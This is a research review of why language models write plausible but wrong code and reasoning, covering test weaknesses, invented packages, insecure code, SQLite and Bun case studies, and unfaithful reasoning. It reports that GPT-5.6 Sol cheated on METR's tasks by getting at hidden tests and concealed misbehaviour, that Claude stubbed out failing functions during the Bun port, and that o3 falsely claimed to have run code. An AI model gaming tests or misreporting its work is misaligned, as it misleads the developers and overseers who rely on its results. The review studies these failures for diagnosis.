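Most of the faults OpenAI describes make a correct solution fail or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI separately counts tests that check too little and so accept incomplete fixes. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the reviewing agents in 4.1%. These shares probably understate how much wrong code passes the tests, because OpenAI counted only tasks it considered broken. When *SWE-ABS* added tests to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

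Strict tests lower the score of a model that solves the task in its own way, and weak tests raise the score of one that writes incomplete fixes. These faults do not cancel out, so two models with the same score can differ a good deal in how often their code is correct.

### Packages that do not exist

Programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Code written by models sometimes includes a package that nobody has published. Installing it usually fails, but anyone can register the unused name, and an attacker who does so can deliver malicious code to every developer who then installs the package. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

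Spracklen and colleagues ran the standard study of invented package names, testing 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and looked up the names in the live registries. Churilov counted a name as invented only if two lookup methods both failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, or if somebody had registered it after the model wrote it.

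| Model | Invented share of packages named | Responses with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts.

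These models have hardly improved on the best of 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 3.59%, and the new figures slightly overstate their progress. Churilov's first version used the package lists from the older study and found rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. The rates later fell partly because correct code was no longer counted as wrong. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package (`import yaml` uses a package called PyYAML), and the first version counted many such imports as invented packages. The older study may have made some of the same mistakes, so the first version's rates are the fairest to compare with its commercial average of 5.2%, and they suggest little or no progress. The open model did much better than the open models of 2024, but many of those were probably smaller.

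Among small models, size makes a large difference to how often they invent packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models and reports that the larger version in each family had a rate 16 to 21 percentage points lower. For Python, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6% of the packages it named, and one with 6.7 billion invented 12.6%. For Rust, the rates were much closer, at 49.1% and 44.8%.

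Pre-training is a likely source of these invented package names. A package name is close to an arbitrary fact, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument, and a model that has not learned the name can still produce one that follows the usual pattern. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, and 54 of them were one character away from a real package. The models came from four companies, so the shared errors suggest a common source. He suggests that they come from public tutorials that refer to packages by informal names, and from naming conventions that models apply too broadly. The audit cannot rule out overlap in later training data as another explanation.

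His results do not establish how much reasoning helps, because he ran the two Claude models without extended thinking and GPT-5.4-mini at minimal effort. None of the models could look anything up. *Slopsquatting*, a test on 100 programming tasks by the security company TrendAI, found that coding agents invented about half as many packages as plain models. But those agents both reasoned and searched the web, so most of the reduction may have come from looking up package names.

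Outside code, more reasoning does not reliably make models fabricate less. In *HalluHard* (2026), greater reasoning effort did not consistently lower the rate of false claims about legal cases. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on terms and entities that do not exist, reasoning models made up answers more often than other models. These comparisons are between different finished models or different settings, so they provide little evidence about the effect of RLVR itself.

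*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) follows one model through training. The researchers trained it with GRPO on school mathematics problems that involved no tools, then gave it tasks where the tool it needed was missing or only an unsuitable one was available. As training progressed, the model got better at mathematics and more often called tools that it did not have. The researchers conclude that strengthening step-by-step reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that rewards on one task can make invention more common on another. Runs with other rewards would be needed to show that the reasoning was responsible. The result may also not extend to invented packages, since a test that runs the code will usually fail when a package is missing.

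Few of the invented names have become dangerous so far. Of 2,282 names, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those registrations contained malware. However, the models suggested at least 23 other names that had carried malware and that the registries had since removed.

### Working code that is insecure

A program can do everything its user asked for and still be unsafe. Suppose a shop's search page pastes the customer's words directly into a database command. The page finds the right products in every ordinary test, but an attacker can type text that the database will run as a command. Security is often an unwritten requirement that is clear from context, so by the definition used here such code is wrong even if it works.

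Benchmarks for this problem test each program for both function and security. Programs that pass only the functional tests are of particular interest because their users would probably accept them. *BaxBench* (2025) tests models on writing the server side of web applications. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. It covers 11 models, and even the leading ones of early 2025 rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure.

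*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tests whether agents write secure code when they add features to existing projects. (Vibe coding means describing what one wants in plain language and letting an agent write the code.) The researchers searched the history of real projects for features that a programmer had first written insecurely and someone had later fixed. They described each feature to the agent without mentioning the security problem, as a typical user would. One set of tests checked whether the agent's feature worked, and another checked whether it blocked the attack that the original code had allowed.

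In this design, the insecure version could be plausible in all three senses. A programmer wrote it, so similar code may well be common in the training data. It was convincing enough to get into the project, and it presumably passed whatever tests the project had at the time. A reward based only on functional tests would not favour the secure version.

But every feature in the benchmark had already led at least one programmer to make a mistake, so failure rates on it are probably higher than for ordinary requests. The benchmark is still a fair test of whether a model accounts for a danger that the user did not mention.

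### Code written to get past the tests

The errors described so far could have come from honest attempts at the task. Auditors have also found deployed models reward hacking, meaning that they got credit by methods the task did not allow.

The clearest measurement comes from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, which tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting a fault in the evaluation or using a forbidden strategy. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.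 METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The results vary so much partly because excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which provide the most information about the upper end of the scale. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It believes the model is not far ahead of its competitors, judging from other benchmarks and the general trend.

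METR can count an attempt as a failure without finding a bug in the code, because a model can cheat and still hand in a correct program. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. A copied official fix is probably correct, but it doesn't show whether the model could have written one. Ma and colleagues removed that history before testing Opus 4.8.

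METR also warns that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so its findings do not estimate how often users will encounter cheating. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also sometimes concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

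A model that looks for a way around the tests is not falling back on common code, because its actions depend on the evaluation and little public code contains anything like them. Cases where a program hides its own failure are harder to attribute. Programmers often write code that catches every error and continues without reporting it. A model may copy that habit from its training data, or it may have learned that a program is more likely to pass if it keeps running. The finished code looks the same either way. The model's written reasoning can help an auditor distinguish the two, if it is available and reflects how the model reached its answer.

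### Which cause would predict which error

We would expect pre-training and a reward based on tests to affect these errors differently. Comparing the deployed model with its version from before RLVR could separate the two effects.

| Error | Would pre-training predict it? | Would a test reward predict it? | Comparison that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches that pass | Yes, where the faulty version is common | Yes, where the tests accept it | Patches from one model before and after RLVR, under the same stricter tests |
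| Invented packages | Yes, because a name can look right without existing | Not directly, if the tests need the package; training on other tasks might increase them | The same prompts before and after RLVR, with every name checked in the registry |
| Insecure working code | Yes, because people write it too | Yes, if the tests cover only function | Two copies of one base model, one of them also rewarded for passing security tests |
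| Code written to get past the tests | Seldom | Yes, if the training tasks can be cheated | Two copies of one base model, trained on tasks with and without the loophole |

"Yes" in both columns does not mean the two causes contribute equally. *SWE-ABS* attributes the shallow patches in its audit to training that rewards passing tests, but it compares only finished agents, so it has no evidence favoring that cause over the other.

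Wrong patches that passed their tests existed before RLVR became common. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual check of 251 patches that GPT-4 wrote using the SWE-Agent software, in which 12.75% were wrong but still passed. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found the same fault in patches by novice programmers, which passed the tests provided but failed others. The error can therefore occur without RLVR. RLVR could still have made it more or less frequent, but we cannot tell which by comparing rates from different years, because the tasks and the audits changed along with the models.

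*The Reasoning Trap* gives a reason not to assume that RLVR must reduce invented packages. A coding reward should discourage them when the program has to load them during the test. But if the training tasks use only Python's built-in library, the reward does not address the problem. Tests can also miss an invented name in code they do not run. One wrong patch that Wang and colleagues inspected tried to catch an error type it had not defined. The patch passed because Python looks up such a name only when an error occurs.

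Comparing the two copies could also provide evidence against the reward as the cause of cheating. If both copies cheat equally often on a new evaluation, the loophole in the training tasks cannot fully explain the cheating.

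## Case reports and developers' judgements

Audits count errors across many tasks but seldom show how any one error came about. A case report examines a single program closely enough to show the fault, though its cause is harder to establish. A 2026 rewrite of SQLite was about 20,000 times slower than the original at a basic operation, while a rewrite of the JavaScript runtime Bun from the same year was soon running on millions of devices.

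### A database that searched every row

SQLite is a small database engine that runs inside other programs. In March 2026 the blog KatanaQuant published benchmarks of a version of SQLite that a language model had rewritten in Rust. The rewrite had 576,000 lines of code and passed its own tests. Looking up 100 rows by primary key, the column that identifies each row, took 0.09 milliseconds in SQLite and 1,815 milliseconds in the rewrite.

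SQLite keeps the rows of an ordinary table in a tree sorted by row number. To find one row, it follows a single branch at each level, so even in a table with a million rows it reads only a few blocks of data. A query can refer to the row number by three built-in names: `rowid`, `oid` and `_rowid_`. Most programmers declare a column of their own instead, and SQLite treats a column declared as `INTEGER PRIMARY KEY` as another name for the row number.

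```sql
CREATE TABLE products (id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY, name TEXT);

SELECT name FROM products WHERE rowid = 5000;  -- tree search
SELECT name FROM products WHERE id = 5000;     -- the rewrite reads every row
```

The rewrite contained a working tree search, but its query planner, which decides how to find rows, used it only when the query contained one of the three built-in column names. For any other column, including the declared primary key, it scanned the whole table.

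Both queries return the same product, so a test that compares only answers cannot tell them apart. KatanaQuant did not name the project, but a commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, identified it as FrankenSQLite after a search. In an earlier Hacker News thread about the project, readers quoted its documentation, which called SQLite's public test suite impossible to port in any meaningful way. The project instead relied on its own Rust tests and on comparing its query results with SQLite's. Several readers replied that nobody should trust a replacement for SQLite that had not run SQLite's tests.

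### What the SQLite case can show

KatanaQuant concluded that models "optimize for plausibility over correctness" and attributed this to training on human feedback. The planner's code does fit all three senses of "plausible". It looks familiar because it checks for the same three names that SQLite recognises, a reviewer could easily approve it, and it passed the tests.

The case is a good illustration of plausible but wrong code, but poor evidence about the cause. The model's training history is unknown, so it could have written this planner because similar code is common, because human raters liked such code, or because a test-based reward never penalised it. There was also no control, such as a second attempt with a speed test, or the same task given to a version of the model from before RLVR. A single failure also cannot provide an error rate, because a rewrite that is 20,000 times too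 slow attracts far more readers than one that works.

The project may also have been unfinished. The README in a fork of FrankenSQLite states that it describes the intended design. The code that ran still kept its tables in memory, and the tree-based storage existed but was not yet connected as the default. KatanaQuant may have tested a different version. Still, a working search that the planner rarely calls is a gap one would expect in a half-built system, whether a person or a model wrote it.

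On Hacker News, one commenter thought it unfair to judge the model by a hidden requirement, and guessed that one sentence asking for equivalent performance would have improved the result. Another replied that this excuse could cover almost anything. His own "hidden requirements" included updating the tests after changing the code and leaving unrelated code alone, and he sometimes had to beg coding agents to do either.

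The second commenter has the better argument. Finding a row quickly by its key is a large part of what a database is for, so the requirement is clear from context even if nobody wrote it down. FrankenSQLite's *PLAN TO PORT SQLITE TO RUST* lists compatibility with SQLite's query language and files, and safe Rust code, among its targets. The README does address speed, presenting SQLite's limit of one writer at a time as a bottleneck to remove, but that goal concerns writing data rather than looking it up. Neither document shows what the prompts contained.

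A third commenter objected to the word "plausible", arguing that models write code similar to their training data, apart from patterns that RLHF or RLVR has "fenced off". This is close to the formula for RLVR with a KL penalty, in which the reward rescales the base model's probabilities. But RLVR can suppress only what its verifier penalises, and a verifier that checks only results would pass a full table scan because it returns the right rows. A reward for speed, like the one Jing and colleagues used, could have penalised the scan.

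Other comments in the thread fit this account. One programmer could not stop agents from using `any`, a TypeScript type that switches off type checking, and another blamed the amount of public code that uses it. Someone else suggested an automatic rule that rejects `any`, so the agent has to fix it before finishing. Another commenter found Claude very good at common web frameworks and much worse at proprietary ones. These are anecdotes from people who chose to join an argument about bad code, so they are weak evidence of how common the problems are.

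### Porting Bun with Claude

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its creator, Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Claude to translate it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. His account is unusually detailed, but he has an interest in the outcome because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

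Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For each task, one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. One of them caught code that released memory while a library was still using it. That code had compiled and, Sumner notes, looked plausible.

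When Claude had translated all the files, none of the code worked. The compiler later reported about 16,000 errors. When asked to get everything to compile, Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with stubs, which compiled but didn't do the task. It also wrote long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says Claude stopped doing both within hours.

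Bun's existing test suite was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests making nearly 1.4 million checks, and it included tests for memory leaks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full run on Bun's test servers. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted and that he confirmed they were running. He also read much of the code, although one person could hardly have checked a million new lines in that time.

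### What the tests and reviewers missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. His team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as in this simplified example:

```
assert(addFile(file) == expected);           // Zig: always adds the file
debug_assert!(add_file(file) == expected);   // Rust: omitted from release builds
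```

Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program adds the file before checking the result. In release builds, Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line, including the call that adds the file. As a result, Bun's development server sometimes failed to reload a changed page, although debug builds worked.

In another regression, Bun crashed on certain text with an odd number of bytes, where the Zig version had ignored the last byte. A third regression came from a temporary value that Claude had left in the code, with a comment about replacing it later. The value reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit.

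The `debug_assert!` error resembles those in the experiments by Thimmaiah and colleagues, in which models misread familiar operators that had new meanings. But here the prompt contained the Zig code, and Sumner had asked for a close translation. Copying the prompt explains the error at least as well as a preference for code that was common in training. The leftover value looks more like unfinished work.

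Nineteen is a minimum, because Sumner could count only the faults that someone had noticed. When he published the figure, the port had no stable release, though people could install a preview and Claude Code had included it since June. Willison (2026) confirmed its use in Claude Code by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy. The stable version followed on 20 August, and Bun (2026) credits it with fixing more than 2,900 issues. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 fixes in October. These totals cover all kinds of problems, including ones older than the port, so they do not show how many errors Claude introduced. The same is true of the 36 security fixes from the week of the merge, described in *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026).

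Prisma, an outside company that runs Bun in its hosting service, reported that the new version solved old problems. One script had leaked memory on the old version, passing 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, but on the Rust version it never went above roughly 118 MiB in 4,096 rounds. Rust frees much of a program's memory automatically, so some improvements of this kind come from the language itself and are weak evidence about Claude's code.

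Piirainen, a less happy user, complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the release had repeatedly missed its announced dates since 7 July. He also pointed to more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting for a decision). This suggests the team was struggling to keep up, but it does not show the port was full of errors.

If the commenter identified the SQLite rewrite correctly, the two projects differed in several ways that matter:

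| | SQLite rewrite | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | New code written from SQLite's documented behaviour | Close translation of existing code |
| Tests | Written for the project, plus comparisons of query results | Large existing suite, run on both versions |
| Main fault reported | Lookups by primary key scan the whole table | 19 known regressions, all fixed by July |

The tests probably explain part of the difference, but the model, the easier kind of task and the money spent may also have contributed. Sumner estimates that the port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. His account contradicts any claim that language models can produce only plausible code. It doesn't show how much RLVR contributed, because the port started as code that did not work and became usable through repeated compiling, testing and review.

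### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, can notice faults that no test covers. In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that agents had written. METR estimated that about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests would not be merged.

That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so an agent would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

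Maintainers could reject a working patch for its style or structure, so the result is not an error rate. This helps explain why it is so much higher than the 11% to 15% of accepted patches that the more careful audits classed as wrong. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The four maintainers came from three well-kept Python projects and may be stricter than most reviewers. In a smaller METR exercise from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of its patches was ready to merge.

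Outside such studies, developers often merge code with much less scrutiny. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of those without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without any explicit review.

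The speed of merging is just as hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, and suggests that the agents' changes may be narrower and easier to check. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, so a fast merge may reflect an easy task. It may also reflect a hurried reviewer or good code. Pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than people's did, so at least some reviewers pay attention to agents' work.

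### Twice the output at one company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one software company as its use of AI increased greatly. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

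The share of pull requests merged, the share later reverted (undone) and the rate of fixes after merging all stayed flat. If AI had made the code much worse, at least the rates of reversions and fixes would probably have risen. But a steady rate still means more faults when output doubles. If 2% of changes are reverted, 1,000 changes lead to 20 reversions and 2,000 lead to 40.

The company also became less likely to notice a fault before merging. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. More of the human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers revert code only after somebody discovers a problem, and a missing check for an empty list can go unnoticed for months. The records end in the month that output approached twice its earlier level, so the newest code had little time to fail.

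The merge rate is also a weak measure because merged pull requests were the company's official target, and reviewers who knew this may have been more willing to approve them. Throughput is only a proxy for productivity, as He and colleagues caution. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, because the early adopters had already been far more productive than their colleagues. This helps separate the tool's effect from differences between developers, but developers still chose when to start using it and how much.

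The company was also an unusually favourable setting, because it did not limit how much AI its engineers could use. The gains were larger in repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones. He and his colleagues could not separate the effects of the three generations of Claude models released during the study, so their results do not show whether newer training made the code more or less reliable.

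### Almost right

Developers often complain about plausible but wrong code. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which had more than 49,000 respondents, the most common frustration with AI tools was answers that are "almost right, but not quite", chosen by 66% of those who answered the question. About 45% said debugging AI-generated code took too much time.

These are percentages of developers, so they are a poor measure of how often the code is wrong. Suppose a developer makes 20 requests a day and 1% of the answers are subtly wrong. After 20 working days, the developer has about a 98% chance of having received at least one such answer, so nearly every regular user could truthfully report the problem. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, the chance would still be about 87%, so a large improvement in the models might hardly change the survey results.

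Self-reports can also miss errors, because developers cannot report an almost-right answer that nobody has caught yet. The people who answer a Stack Overflow survey are not a random sample of programmers, and they used many different models for many kinds of work. The survey dates from the middle of 2025, before several generations of coding models, so its figures describe older tools than the ones used in the Bun port.

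## Plausible but wrong reasoning, and overconfidence

Models usually explain how they reached an answer and describe what they tested, and they sometimes state how sure they are. In most RLVR, the verifier checks only the final answer or program, so a response with a wrong explanation can earn the same reward as one with a correct explanation.

Suppose a training problem asks for 16/64 in lowest terms. One response divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. Another crosses out the 6 in each number, which also leaves 1/4. Both match the answer key and earn a reward of 1. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it makes the crossing-out more likely along with the answer. The error shows up only on other problems, such as 12/24, where crossing out the 2s gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

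A code verifier runs the program but ignores the text around it. A model could submit `average_rating` without the check for an empty list and claim that the shop's database lists only products with ratings. The program would pass the three weak tests, and training would make both the code and the invented reason more likely. A reviewer who believed that reason would see no need to test an empty list.

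### Valid steps and coherent steps

The most favourable evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who proposed CoT-Pass@K. They found that sound reasoning became more common during RLVR. After 400 steps, however, only about 70% of the right answers had sound reasoning in the median case, even on training questions that the model answered correctly nearly every time. More training on these questions cannot help, because the attempts all earn the same reward.

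They also tested the reasoning as training data by fine-tuning fresh copies of the base model on responses from different stages of RLVR. Copies trained on later responses generally did better on new competition problems, even when the judge had found errors in those responses. A response with one flawed step can evidently still contain a lot of useful reasoning, which a single verdict of "flawed" doesn't reflect. Some of the verdicts may also have been wrong, since the judge was a model with 8 billion parameters.

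Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* that RLVR makes reasoning more coherent without necessarily making it valid. They call reasoning coherent if its steps contain no detectable errors, such as a false premise or an arithmetic slip. To be valid, the reasoning as a whole must also establish the answer. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school word problems and had GPT-4o label the errors. On problems that only the trained model solved, its reasoning was coherent about 85% of the time, and the base model's was coherent 0% of the time.

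That comparison is nearly worthless because they counted reasoning as coherent only if the answer was right, which makes the base model's 0% true by definition. The same rule prevented them from finding coherent reasoning that led to a wrong answer, which is the case their conclusion is about. In addition, GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 57.8% of a test set.

### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

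Even valid reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short. Let p_k be the probability the model gives to its eventual answer after only the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Their first measure is

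```
causal importance  =  average over k of D( p_k , p_T )
```

where D is a measure of the difference between two probabilities. A value near zero means the model had settled on the answer before it wrote any reasoning.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough to stand alone. Another model reads the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it, and the reasoning is sufficient if the model gives the same answer both times. This does not test validity, since a clear but mistaken derivation could do well, and a correct one would do badly if it mentioned "the second row" without repeating the numbers.

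Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of generated puzzle. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where RLVR improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out line equations and computed where they met. On matrix puzzles, it got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Where both measures ended up low, a copy of the model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better, so the reasoning had contributed little.

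The decline is avoidable. Training on a small set of good worked solutions before RLVR raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, and kept accuracy at the level of ordinary RLVR. Another remedy is to reward individual steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models got their best score for logically well-formed reasoning when 90% of the reward depended on the steps and 10% on the answer. But that score was only 0.60, and since the step reward favours steps that match a reference solution, it may penalise valid solutions that differ from the reference.

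### Shortcuts in released models

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts in the written solutions of released models. They counted a right answer as a shortcut if the model had guessed, searched or recalled it where the problem called for a derivation. A panel of language models judged eleven models' 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The share of right answers that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison. For GPT-5.5 it was 21.0%.

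These figures include some valid solutions, so they are not rates of invalid reasoning. In one flagged solution, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it skips the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the final multiplication proves the answer. Recalling a chemical compound and checking it against one clue is much worse, since another compound might fit the same clue.

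The panel agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions, and Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds. That does not follow when shortcuts are uncommon. With those error rates, the panel would flag too many solutions whenever fewer than about 30% were really shortcuts, and most of the eleven models had rates below that. (On easy problems it flagged only 2.2%, so its false alarms are probably rarer there.)

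Successive versions of the same model mostly took fewer shortcuts. On a smaller set of problems, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. Newer versions were usually also better at the problems, and models take more shortcuts when they are stuck, so the trend does not necessarily reflect a change in what developers reward.

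When Ren and colleagues told three models to derive their answers and allowed them to say they couldn't, the share of shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% under the strictest wording. The models declined 22.5% of the problems, up from none. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, but the share of correct answers reached without a shortcut fell by only 3.4 points. So these models could often identify problems they had no proper solution for, but by default they answered anyway.

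### Proofs of false theorems

A request to prove something false tests this default more severely, because no valid proof exists. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of a plausible but false statement. For example, one problem originally asked for a proof that a polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered version asked for a proof that all its roots are real. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the changes. A model failed if it tried to prove the statement without identifying it as false. GPT-5-mini judged the responses and agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

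GPT-5 had the lowest failure rate of the ten models, 29.0%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 failed 70.2% of the time. The 29.0% includes 183 problems that originally asked for a number or formula. On the other 321, which asked for proofs from the start, GPT-5 failed 38.9% of the time. It failed less often when it could solve the original problem (21.5%) than when it could not (47.7%), so difficulty explains some of the failures. But telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first cut its failure rate by 34.1 percentage points, so it was often able to notice the fault but didn't do so unprompted.

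Petrov and colleagues also made it look as if the model had proposed the false theorem itself, and failure rates rose by up to 15.6 points. That is a bad sign for agents that have to check their own work, although the conversation was artificial.

Later models have improved unevenly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a similar test based on research papers from early 2026. Its 87 statements are altered claims from the papers' abstracts, and a model passes if it calls the statement false or says that it cannot prove the statement. The table shows results from May 2026 beside the same models' scores for genuine proofs at the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has only six problems.

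| Model | Olympiad proofs | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 was already excellent at proving true statements but claimed to prove 62% of the false ones. Research statements are harder to refute than competition problems, so this result isn't evidence that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5. GPT-5.5 gained 34 points over GPT-5.4 on the same test, which is solid evidence of progress.

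*Euston* (2026) points out that a model could get a perfect score on a test containing only false statements by refusing every request. GPT-5.5's olympiad score shows that it does not do this. The same paper attributes false proofs to the training reward: a model optimised to solve problems learns that only an answer can be rewarded, so it writes a fluent derivation even when no correct one exists. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. In textbooks, "prove that" almost always introduces a true statement, so a model could learn from pre-training alone to continue with a proof. Petrov and colleagues also cite Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), who trace such agreeableness to human raters and reward models that favour persuasive falsehoods. Separating these causes would require giving the same false theorems to one model before and after each stage of training.

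### Claims to have run code

A language model can give a false account of its work on a program as easily as on a proof. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code it could not run. For a programmer, a false claim such as "I ran this on an empty list and it returned `None`" is worse than an ordinary bug, because it discourages the one check that would find the bug.

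Pre-training could produce false claims of having run code, since programmers often write online that they ran something and what it printed. RLVR does not penalize these claims if the verifier doesn't check them. A bad reward can even teach the behavior directly. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a model rewarded for using the word "python" learned to write something like code and make up the output. Transluce's finding doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, because it concerns a single finished model whose training OpenAI has not described in detail.

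Falsely claiming to have run a program should be easier to train away than writing a bad proof. The software around a model can record every program the model runs, so a verifier could subtract points for any claimed run that is missing from the record.

### Why pass-or-fail rewards favour guessing

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is different from accuracy, since someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but cannot predict how any toss will land.

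Suppose a model could write a program that has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If passing earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, submitting the program earns 0.05 on average, and writing "I don't know how to do this" earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever the chance of passing is above zero. Kalai and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmarks. If a failed program earned −1 instead, the average reward for submitting would be 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.90, and guessing would be better only when the program was more likely to pass than fail.

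The reward directly discourages declining to answer, but it does not depend on whether the model expresses doubt alongside a program. A model that submits `average_rating` with the remark "this will crash if there are no ratings" gets the same reward as one that submits it without the remark. With a KL penalty, the ideal solution would include the remark with a given program as often as the base model did.

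### How GRPO can produce overconfidence

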